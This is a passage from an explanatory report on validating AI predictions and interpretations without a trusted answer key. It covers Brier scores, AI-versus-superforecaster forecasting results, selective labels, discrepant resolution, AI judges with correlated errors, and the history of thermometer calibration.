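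Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the AI assigned to the observation, penalises this vagueness. Calculated from the probability densities with natural logarithms, it is 2.38 for the precise prediction and 2.59 for the vague one, which reverses the ranking. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes the AI's beliefs, so an AI that never changes its beliefs would have none. Researchers still disagree about what should count as surprise. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) proposes a measure of how much new observations add to what a system has learned, and uses it to decide when the system should change how it collects data.

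Evaluators can detect overly vague predictions if they have many of them. When a model's probabilities are correct, the surprise index for a continuous quantity falls below 0.1 in a tenth of cases, below 0.2 in a fifth, and so on. If almost all the values are close to 1, the model's stated uncertainty is too high. This check would catch an AI that always gives a standard deviation of 5 when its errors are usually about 1. It would not catch AI B, which made no prediction about the distance, or AI C, whose observations contain the same error as its predictions.

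Ratheesh and colleagues compare their index with two established tests for Kalman filters, programs that estimate the state of a moving object from noisy measurements. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) compares each new measurement with the one the filter predicted, so engineers can calculate it during a real flight. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) compares the filter's estimate with the object's true state, which engineers normally have only in a simulation. A filter whose altimeter always reads a thousand feet too high can pass the NIS test because its predictions contain the same error, but it fails the NEES test as long as the true altitude comes from another source.

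## Later events and physical measurements as the standard

Surprise measures the difference between an AI's predictions and its own observations, so a constant error in both can cancel out. Outcome-referenced evaluation compares the predictions with observations from an independent source, such as a separate radar, a laboratory or an official election count. Neither the AI nor the experts supply the reference answer, so the evaluation can show that either is right when the other is wrong. For example, if an AI predicts that two aircraft will pass three nautical miles apart, every controller on a panel predicts eight, and an independent radar measures three, the AI was right and the panel was wrong.

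Forecasting tournaments use this standard on a large scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the models forecast outcomes that are not yet known, so they cannot have seen the answers in training.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually state a probability instead of a plain yes or no. The Brier score measures how far these probabilities were from what happened. For *N* yes-or-no events,

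Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose an AI gives a conflict between two aircraft a probability of 0.8, and a controller gives it 0.6. If the conflict occurs, the AI does better, with a score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 against the controller's (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not occur, the controller does better, with a score of 0.36 against the AI's 0.64.

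If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The second part comes from chance, so no forecaster can avoid it.

Chance is also why evaluators need many cases. Suppose that conflicts of this kind occur 80 per cent of the time, so the AI's forecast is exactly right. Its expected score is 0.16, better than the controller's 0.20, but the AI still does worse in one case out of five. The difference between their scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.16, four times the expected gap of 0.04. Evaluators would need 64 independent cases for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, and even then a statistical test would miss it about half the time. If the controller had said 0.75 instead of 0.6,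 they would need about 1,000 cases.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts on too few cases. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and Good Judgment is a company that sells their forecasts. Over 16 races, their average Brier score was 0.086, against 0.101 for the prices on Polymarket, a betting market. These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win there would change them to 0.108 and 0.130, so one race could move either score by more than the original gap between them. The races were also not independent. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Democrats won all three, and a single national swing could explain much of that.

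### AI and skilled human forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions drawn from statistical series, such as share prices, and on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters.

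Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

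The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal method. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

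Copying is a more serious problem for judging how well an AI interprets events. On market questions, models may be given the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. According to Good Judgment, an earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they received, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for 527 separate tests. An AI that repeats a good price will score well, and comparing its forecast with the outcome cannot reveal how it arrived at that forecast.

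The forecasting platform Metaculus deals with some of these objections by giving both sides the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions in common. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, and hid the Pros' forecasts from them. The Pros could read and discuss one another's forecasts. For an event that occurs, the bot team's score is

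100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so a negative average means that the Pros were more accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the following season.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
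| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 by giving a probability of 0.49 to an outcome to which the Pros gave 0.60, and −0.26 by giving it 0.598. The spring result had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may have had a modest lead, or the bots a smaller one. Individual Pros still do well, and in the summer four of the ten beat every bot.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, on 5 September 2026, with other AIs second and fifth. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best available, and the cup covers only four months, so it does not test forecasts over several years. Overall, the evidence from 2026 supports near parity between AI and skilled human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. It does not yet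 establish that AI is better, although outcomes could show this if AI's lead were large enough.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Medicine can also replace the experts' answer with the patient's own report of pain. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis by the damage they see on an X-ray. Black patients report more knee pain on average than other patients, and most of this difference remains when researchers compare patients with the same grade. Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, asked whether the X-rays contain signs of pain that the grades leave out.

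Researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' questionnaire reports of pain rather than radiologists' grades. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the data, which came from a long-term study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

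To find out how much of the racial gap a measure explains, the researchers compared the average difference in pain before and after adjusting for that measure:

share explained = 1 − (adjusted gap / original gap)

The radiologists' grades explained 9 per cent of the gap in pain, while the network's predictions explained 43 per cent. *Assessing Pain Research* describes this as about five times the earlier rate, and adds that the network predicted patients' pain 61 per cent better than traditional measures. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result by saying that the model eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment, since 57 per cent of the gap in pain remained unexplained.

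The same article makes the better point that patients' reports, which Pierson and colleagues used as their standard, are not limited by clinicians' judgement the way an answer key written by clinicians is.

However, two people with the same joint damage can feel different amounts of pain because of their sleep, their mood or an injury elsewhere in the leg. The radiologists were grading damage, not predicting pain, so the study does not show that they read the X-rays badly. A fairer comparison would have them predict pain from the same images.

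A network could predict pain better without finding any damage in the joint. If a patient's race could be inferred from an X-ray, for example through differences in equipment between clinics, the network could predict more pain for Black patients and so account for part of the racial gap in pain. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the predictions also track pain among patients of the same race.

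Self-reports have their own errors. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* calls them the gold standard for pain, but notes that they depend on how well patients can communicate and that health workers can influence them. The right target depends on the decision. A doctor who wants to relieve pain needs to know about the pain, while a researcher testing a drug that protects cartilage needs a measurement of the cartilage. Surgeons can inspect knee cartilage directly, but only in patients whose doctors have decided to operate.

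### When someone acts on the prediction

Election forecasts rarely change the result, but air traffic controllers use forecasts to change what happens. If an AI warns of a conflict between two aircraft and the controller turns one of them, the conflict never occurs, and the warning would be counted as a false alarm in a simple comparison with the outcome.

Each pair of aircraft has two possible outcomes, *Y*(0) if the controller leaves them alone and *Y*(1) if she intervenes. The AI predicted *Y*(0), but once she intervenes, the radar can record only *Y*(1). *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, identifies this as a basic obstacle to evaluating such algorithms and criticises the many methods that treat decisions and outcomes as independent.

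Suppose an AI issues 100 conflict warnings, each about a different pair of aircraft, and 90 of the pairs would come too close if nobody acted. Controllers turn an aircraft in 85 of those 90 pairs and in two of the other ten. Only five pairs then come too close, so 5 per cent of the warnings appear to have been correct, when the true figure is 90 per cent. If evaluators count only the 13 pairs that the controllers left alone, the figure is five out of 13, or 38 per cent. Both figures fall as controllers resolve more of the conflicts.

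Rewording the forecast as "if nobody intervenes, these aircraft will conflict" does not solve the problem. Controllers mostly leave aircraft alone when they consider them safe, so even a perfect record of untouched pairs describes an unusual group. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses the same difficulty in political forecasting. A market crash might be more likely in years when a certain party wins, for reasons that have nothing to do with the party, so a conditional forecast does not say what its victory would cause. (The article also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier.)

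### When the decision determines which cases are checked

A decision can also hide an outcome without changing it. A biopsy does not change whether a patient has cancer, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect of having it. Machine learning researchers call the resulting data selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical statisticians have long studied nearly the same problem under the name verification bias.

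Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Doctors suspect cancer in 160 of the 1,000 and biopsy them, and 60 of those 160 have it. An AI that examines all 1,000 patients flags 50 of those 60, and 30 of the 40 whose cancer the doctors missed.

| | Cancers detected, out of all 100 | Cancers detected, out of the 60 confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (60%) | 60 (100%) |
| AI | 80 (80%) | 50 (83%) |

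The AI is much better at finding cancer, but the doctors appear to miss no cases, because every case confirmed by biopsy is one that a doctor suspected. If the evaluators also assume that patients without a biopsy are healthy, they will count the 30 extra cancers that the AI found as false alarms. A biopsy is an excellent physical measurement, but the doctors decide who gets one, so their judgement again limits how accurate the AI can appear.

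Training a model on such data causes the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the model estimates how likely a condition is among people whom a human already expected to have it, rather than among people in general.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a bail decision keeps a defendant in jail before trial, it hides the outcome that a risk score is meant to predict. A jailed defendant cannot fail to appear in court, so nobody learns whether the judge's fear was justified. If an algorithm would have released that person, there is no outcome against which to check its judgement.

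### Simulation replay and randomised assignment

Evaluators can sometimes estimate the missing outcome, *Y*(0), for an individual pair of aircraft by rerunning a simulation without the intervention. They load the positions, speeds and planned routes from just before the controller's instruction, leave that instruction out, and measure how close the aircraft come to each other. They can do this even for pairs that would be unsafe to leave alone in reality.

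The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. In the example of the two aircraft on crossing routes, both fly at 480 knots and would pass 0.7 nautical miles apart. If the second had been flying at 470 knots, the closest distance would be 1.2 nautical miles. Both distances count as a conflict, but a similar error could change the verdict on a pair that would pass 4.8 nautical miles apart.

Replay also assumes that people would otherwise have acted as they did. A pilot might have seen the other aircraft and turned without an instruction, and the controller might have dealt differently with a third aircraft. Such responses make little difference over four minutes of straight flight but a great deal over half an hour. If the simulator and the AI use the same model of aircraft movement, replay will not reveal errors in that model.

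Randomisation needs no such model. In the cancer example, the evaluators could randomly choose 84 of the 840 patients whom the doctors did not biopsy, and examine them with the same care. They would expect to find four cancers, of which the AI had flagged three. Each patient in the sample represents ten, so the evaluators would estimate that the doctors had missed 40 cancers and that the AI had flagged 30 of them. The estimate of 40 would have a large standard error, about 18, because the sample could easily contain two or six cancers instead of four.

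Randomly deciding who receives an intervention can likewise show its average effect, or how often a warning is correct when nobody acts on it, but not what would have happened to one particular patient or pair of aircraft. These estimates depend on staff following the assignment, on the treatment of one case not affecting another, and on the trial cases resembling those the AI will handle later. Random assignment is also unethical for many decisions. For example, only in a simulator could controllers leave a random half of predicted conflicts unresolved to find out whether the aircraft collide.

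Without randomisation, evaluators must rely on stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results under two conditions. Among people with the same recorded data, the decision to check someone must be unrelated to the outcome, and everyone must have had a real chance of being checked. A doctor who orders a biopsy because a patient looks unwell breaks the first condition if nobody recorded that impression. In such cases, the paper can generally give only a range of possible results. The 2018 paper on expert consistency argues that the second condition often fails too. If every doctor agrees that a certain kind of patient needs no biopsy, the records contain no outcomes for such patients, and more data of the same kind will not help.

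### Correct readings before bad outcomes

Even a complete set of outcomes mainly tests projection, the third level of situation awareness, and is weaker evidence about comprehension. Scoring diagnoses by patient survival, for example, can favour a wrong diagnosis over a correct one. A patient may die after an AI correctly diagnoses a bacterial infection and the doctor gives the right antibiotic, while another patient may recover after an AI mistakes a virus for a bacterial infection and the antibiotic does nothing.

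A final result depends on both an interpretation and the action that followed. Stair AI (2026), which sells software for recording the reasoning of AI agents, ran a contest in which 56 agents bet on matches at the football World Cup. In 24 per cent of the bets, the agent bet against the outcome that its recorded reasoning most supported. According to the company, 68 per cent of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities. These figures come from a press release, the company has a commercial interest in them, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it made the choice. But the contest illustrates why profit is a poor measure of interpretation. A Brier score calculated from the stated probabilities would at least exclude the betting decisions.

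Checking an AI's predictions against later events would not reveal a correct prediction that rests on a wrong interpretation. Suppose an aircraft begins to descend without permission because its cabin is losing pressure, and an AI concludes that the pilot misheard an instruction. On either explanation, the aircraft will cross the level of another aircraft below it within a minute. The AI predicts the conflict and is scored as correct. Testing it on a thousand similar cases would not expose the misunderstanding, since both explanations lead to the same prediction.

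The evaluators need a question on which the explanations differ, such as the altitude at which the aircraft will stop descending. A pilot who has misheard an instruction will probably level off at the altitude he thinks he was given, while one whose cabin is losing pressure will usually try to reach about 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without masks. If the controller asks the pilot what is wrong, his answer may show which explanation is right before the aircraft levels off, but the evaluators can use it to test the AI only if they recorded the AI's explanation before he replied.

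## Circular validation and ways out of it

Often no later event or measurement settles whether an interpretation was right, so evaluators have to build a reference standard from what they have. That standard can easily depend partly on the AI they are testing. This is circular validation, and it can raise an AI's score without making it right more often. It arises in four main ways, which need different remedies.

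### One source for the rules and the test

In the AISA experiment, the system's rules and the events that tested them were based on the same list of monitoring tasks. With simulated data, this dependence can be complete, because whoever writes the simulator decides everything that happens in it. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) describes a case from an earlier version of its data set.

HCCD-DS consists of simulated decisions in healthcare, cybersecurity and the management of networked devices. An AI recommends an action, a simulated person accepts or overrides it, and researchers can train a model to predict that choice. On the first version, a model reached an F1 score of 0.95, which Kesgin traced to its learning the simulator's rules. The score would therefore have been just as high if real doctors behaved quite differently.

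The second version has 15,000 decisions by 50 simulated practitioners, who differ in expertise and in their tolerance for risk. Their trust in the AI also changes as they go. A success closes 5 per cent of the gap between their trust and full trust, while a failure costs them 15 per cent of the trust they have, so a trust of 0.50 rises to 0.525 or falls to 0.425. The probability of an override is

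*P*(override) = (1 − *T*)(1 − *C*)[1 + *ER*(1 − *K*)] + 0.02

where *T* is the person's effective trust, *C* the AI's stated confidence, *E* expertise, *R* the risk in the situation and *K* the tolerance for risk. (For people with little expertise, Kesgin caps the probability at 0.04.)

Models now do little better than a fixed rule that always predicts acceptance. The simulated people accept about 90 per cent of the recommendations in the test set, so the rule gets an F1 score of 0.856 when acceptances and overrides are weighted by how common they are. When both count equally, the rule gets 0.47 and the trained models get between 0.47 and 0.55. Kesgin concludes that models can no longer trivially recover the simulated people's behaviour, which reduces the risk of circular validation.

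The low scores are weak evidence for this, because a model that had recovered the formula would also score low. With typical values (*C* = 0.78, *T* = 0.64 and middling values for the rest), the formula gives an override probability of about 11 per cent. Even with *C* = 0.50 and *T* = 0.40, it gives only 35 per cent. Someone who knew the formula would predict acceptance almost every time, just like the fixed rule. Researchers would have to compare the model's probabilities with the formula's to find out whether the model had recovered it. Unpredictable data are also not necessarily realistic, since a simulator that tossed a coin would be even harder to predict.

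Kesgin's formulas also determine the outcomes. An override succeeds with a probability of 0.52 + 0.38*E* − 0.12*R*(1 − *K*), which gives a perfect expert an advantage of 38 percentage points over a complete novice. In the data, 81 per cent of experts' overrides succeeded and 50 per cent of novices' did. The paper's abstract presents this difference as an empirical result, but it mainly confirms that the program follows the formula. However, Kesgin recommends the data only for testing methods before real practitioners use them, not to replace records of real decisions. Testing against such records, or against cases written by people who have never seen the rules, avoids this kind of circularity.

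### Reviewers who see the AI's answer

Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when a test's result contributes to the reference standard used to judge that test. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study on whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so it influences the outcome used to judge its accuracy. The paper found the same bias in three studies of how police officers recognise drug-impaired drivers. In all three, the standard field sobriety test was both part of the officers' method and the reference standard for impairment.

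A test result can also influence a reviewer when it is not formally part of the standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias. Someone who knows that the test was positive may search the reference images more carefully for signs of disease. The article's example is a study that compared ultrasound with venograms, which are X-rays of the veins. The study report did not indicate that anyone had read the venograms without knowing the ultrasound results.

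Suppose an AI and a group of experts each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each is right on 900, and both are wrong on the same 60, so they disagree on 80. The AI is right on 40 of those. If the experts write the answer key without seeing the AI's answers, the AI matches the key on 920 cases. Suppose instead that they see its answers first and adopt them in 60 of the 80 disagreements, 30 where the AI is right and 30 where it is wrong. The AI then matches the key on 980 cases, although its answers have not changed and the key still contains 100 mistakes.

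Hiding the AI's answers from the reviewers keeps those answers from influencing the answer key, but it can make the key less accurate if the AI has noticed something real. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a study of two types of scan, describes the same problem. No single test can establish whether Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, is present in the small bowel, so a panel of experts has to judge from several sources. Showing the panel the scans under study may make the scans look more accurate than they are, but withholding them may lead the panel to the wrong diagnosis.

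As a compromise, the panel can record an opinion without the scans, then look at them and make a final decision. The METRIC researchers considered this impractical for a study of their size. It may be worth the effort in an evaluation of AI, because it produces two answer keys. The first, recorded before the experts see the AI's output, is independent of the AI. Comparing it with the second shows where the AI changed the experts' minds, and evaluators can concentrate any further tests on those cases.

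Hiding the AI's answers from the people who label the data does not prevent mistakes that come from shared information. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no sign in the 44 dental studies they reviewed that a model's output had entered the human labels. But in most of the studies, the human labels were based on the same image the model used, and both will miss a lesion that the image does not show. None of the 11 studies that used AI to read three-dimensional scans had a reference standard independent of the scan.

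The two researchers extend their earlier calculation to include such shared blind spots:

sensitivity to disease = *S*ₘ*S*ₕ + (1 − λ)(1 − *P*ₘ)(1 − *S*ₕ)

Here *S*ₘ and *P*ₘ are the model's sensitivity and specificity when judged against the reader, *S*ₕ is the reader's own sensitivity to disease, and λ runs from 0 (no extra overlap) to 1 (the model misses everything the reader missed). With the earlier values (*S*ₘ = 0.90, *P*ₘ = 0.98 and *S*ₕ = 0.27), the model finds 26 per cent of the disease if λ is 0 and 24 per cent if λ is 1. If its specificity were 0.90, the figures would be 32 and 24 per cent. Researchers cannot determine λ from the reader's labels alone, and a model might also find lesions that the reader missed. To measure either, they need information that the model did not have.

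### Re-reviewing only the disagreements

Rechecking every case takes a lot of work, so evaluators often recheck only those where the AI and the experts disagree. Suppose they do this for the same 1,000 cases, using the key that the experts wrote without seeing the AI's answers, and make no mistakes.

| | Cases | AI actually right | AI credited after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | 860 | 860 |
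| Only the AI right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the experts right | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 960 |

The review corrects every mistake it looks at, but it never looks at the 60 that the AI and the experts share. In general,

credited score = true accuracy + share of cases on which both are wrong

so an AI gains by making the same mistakes as the experts. A second AI that is right on 940 cases and shares only ten of the experts' mistakes would get credit for 950, fewer than the first AI, although it is more accurate. An exact copy of the experts would get credit for all 1,000, because there would be nothing to review.

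In medical testing, this practice is called discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using it to revise results. In its example, a new test and an existing method agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9 per cent. After a reference standard settles the nine disagreements, the apparent agreement rises to 99.5 per cent. But both methods were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed. In the revised table, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, when it really detects 44 of 51.

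This kind of revision can only raise the score, as with the audit of failed programming problems. FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. In the example, doing so for all nine disagreements would raise it to about 98 per cent on average.

Two studies of respiratory virus tests handled disagreements between tests differently. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* used a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed about any of four viruses, then took the majority result as the standard for a separate analysis. Where the first two tests agreed, a third result could not have changed the majority. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and the existing one in 31. The study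 reported these numbers but did not reclassify any results, because the third test had its own limits and was used only on the disagreements.

Reviewing the disagreements against a reference standard can still show which of two methods is right more often, but FDA accepts that it cannot generally show by how much. It can show the difference in the number of correct answers on the same cases, because cases that both methods get right or both get wrong do not affect that difference. In FDA's example, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements and the existing method in one, a difference of seven. The full results confirm this, with 212 correct answers for the new test and 205 for the existing method. The difference in sensitivity remains unknown, because the disagreements do not show how many patients have the condition.

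A reliable review of the disagreements can show that the AI was more accurate than the experts on these cases. To estimate how accurate it was, evaluators also have to check some of the cases on which everyone agreed. In the example of the 1,000 cases, they could check a random 92 of the 920 agreed cases and would expect to find six shared mistakes. Because they checked one agreed case in ten, they would estimate 60 shared mistakes in total. This brings the estimate of the AI's accuracy back to 90 per cent, with a standard error of just over two percentage points. To reduce that error to one point, they would have to check about 330 agreed cases.

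### An AI judge that makes the same mistakes

Evaluators increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. If the judge has no answer key and makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will probably accept the wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once in its own words and once by choosing from a list of options. The judges marked the free-form answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy independently of the judges, and to measure how similar its mistakes were to the judge's.

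Goel and colleagues measure similarity with a formula like Cohen's kappa, in which the expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the AI and the experts agree on 92 per cent. With unrelated mistakes they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent, so their similarity is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. The measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option, and it does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

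All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models and should score them highly, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 per cent.

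Many leaderboards exclude the judge from the ranking so that it cannot favour itself, but its bias also extends to any model that makes similar mistakes, including those from other developers.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown only correlations, since nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions.

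In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-generated data in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) cite evidence that leading models fail on the same benchmark questions, and that this overlap is greater among more capable models. They also report that errors are strongly correlated across models and prompts in economic data, such as classifications of congressional bills and financial headlines. Replacing one AI judge with three may therefore help less than it seems.

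An evaluator can reduce the circularity by giving the judge information that the model being judged did not have, such as a verified answer. The judge then only has to compare two answers instead of solving the task itself. If most cases have no verified answer, the evaluator can obtain answers for a random sample and measure how often the judge accepts mistakes.

### How thermometers came to correct the senses

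These remedies all need some independent source of correct answers. If human judgement is the only source, there may still be a way to justify trusting an AI over it, since people have come to trust instruments over their own judgement before. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how this happened with thermometers.

Before there were thermometers, people judged heat by touch. The earliest instruments had no numerical scale and showed only whether something was warmer or colder. People had reason to trust them because they broadly agreed with touch: their readings rose near a fire and fell in the snow. But touch is sometimes inconsistent. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, so people could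 prefer it in such cases without a higher standard to prove it right, because their own senses had shown that touch was unreliable there.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Each new standard starts from the old one, agrees with it in most cases, and then corrects it. The early instruments helped establish that melting ice and boiling water have nearly constant temperatures under controlled conditions. Instrument makers could then mark these two points on a tube and divide the distance between them into 100 degrees.

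Equal divisions on a thermometer are correct only if the liquid inside expands evenly, and liquids expand differently. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all show 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, because their makers set them that way. But when the mercury thermometer shows 50, the alcohol one shows about 44 and the water one about 26. We would already need to know the true temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly.

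In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. He calculated what the temperature of each mixture should be and found that mercury thermometers came closest to those values. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

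In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. If two of them give different readings at the same temperature, at least one is wrong, and no theory of heat is needed to see this. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. At high temperatures they disagreed by several degrees, because some kinds of glass expand more than others. He then compared air thermometers filled with air at different densities. These agreed closely, so he chose air.

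Agreement did not prove that air thermometers were right, since a whole type of instrument can share an error. But the test was demanding because Regnault deliberately varied what might have made them disagree. If he had compared ten mercury thermometers made from the same glass, they would all have agreed.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

Evaluators can begin in the same way, with cases that people judge reliably. If an AI regularly misreads obvious conflicts between aircraft, evaluators have no grounds for trusting it over controllers on difficult ones.

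Human experts often disagree. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays independently and disagreed on 22 per cent of the teeth. If the question has a correct answer, at least one of them was wrong each time they disagreed. This is a good reason to look for a better standard, but not yet to accept the AI's answer, because a program can be consistent and still be wrong every time.

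Some cases, such as scripted events in a simulator or tumours confirmed by biopsy, can serve as fixed points, as melting ice and boiling water do for thermometers. They are necessary, but they provide limited evidence about the cases in between. The mercury and water thermometers agreed at both fixed points and still differed by 24 degrees in the middle. Traffic situations, unlike temperatures, don't lie on a single line from easy to difficult, so an AI that succeeds at both ends may fail at something in between that has no counterpart in either.

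The early agreement between thermometers and touch was informative partly because nobody had made thermometers by copying people's sensations. Many AI systems learn from experts' labels, so their agreement with experts may be imitation. They can still become more accurate than the source of their labels. Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. On average, the smaller models answered 79.2 per cent of the test questions correctly, and the larger ones answered 82.5 per cent correctly after training. The researchers could measure this improvement only because they had the correct answers.

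Regnault's method applies to AI only if evaluators can vary the likely causes of error. For an AI that reads radar data, they could train several versions on different data and with different sensors. Ten copies of one model with slightly different instructions would probably share many of the same errors, like thermometers made from the same glass.

The greatest difference between thermometers and AI models is that thermometers are stable. A mercury thermometer that works in water will also work in wine, and it will still work next year. According to Dell and Rambachan, the errors of AI models can change from one kind of input to another in ways that people predict poorly, and models tend to get worse as cases become less like their training data. Developers also withdraw and replace their models. Evaluators therefore have to repeat much of the validation for each new model and each new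 use, whereas trust in thermometers could accumulate over centuries.

### Explicit criteria instead of a trusted judge

Dell and Rambachan offer a way to validate AI without deciding in advance whether people or machines are the better judges. They write, "Validation does not privilege (fallible) humans over (fallible) AI." Instead, it gives priority to an explicit criterion that specifies what counts as a correct answer and how to treat borderline cases.

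To identify newspaper articles that convey uncertainty over economic policy, one researcher might count certain words, while another asks a language model about each article. Both methods sound reasonable, but they can give different results. If the researchers first write down what counts as economic policy uncertainty, they can score both methods against that definition and trace the disagreements to particular articles. The evidence for a correct answer can come from people, scientific instruments, official records or the predictions of a theory. Human labels are useful because others can check whether the labels follow the definition.

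The method that Dell and Rambachan recommend is to apply the criterion carefully to a random sample and use it to correct the AI's results:

corrected average = AI's average over all cases + average of (careful label − AI's label) in the sample

Suppose an AI examines 10,000 recorded pairs of aircraft and reports a conflict in 8 per cent of them. Reviewers measure the distances in a random sample of 400 pairs and apply the written separation minimum. They find ten false alarms and two conflicts that the AI missed, so the AI's rate in the sample was too high by 8/400, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting this gives a corrected estimate of 6 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

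The correction requires no assumptions about how the AI works and remains valid even if the AI is badly biased. A less accurate AI only makes the estimate less precise. The random sample also includes cases on which the AI and the reviewers agree, so evaluators do not have to assume that agreement means correctness, as they do in discrepant resolution. But the reviewers need to apply the criterion without seeing the AI's labels, or the correction will be too small.

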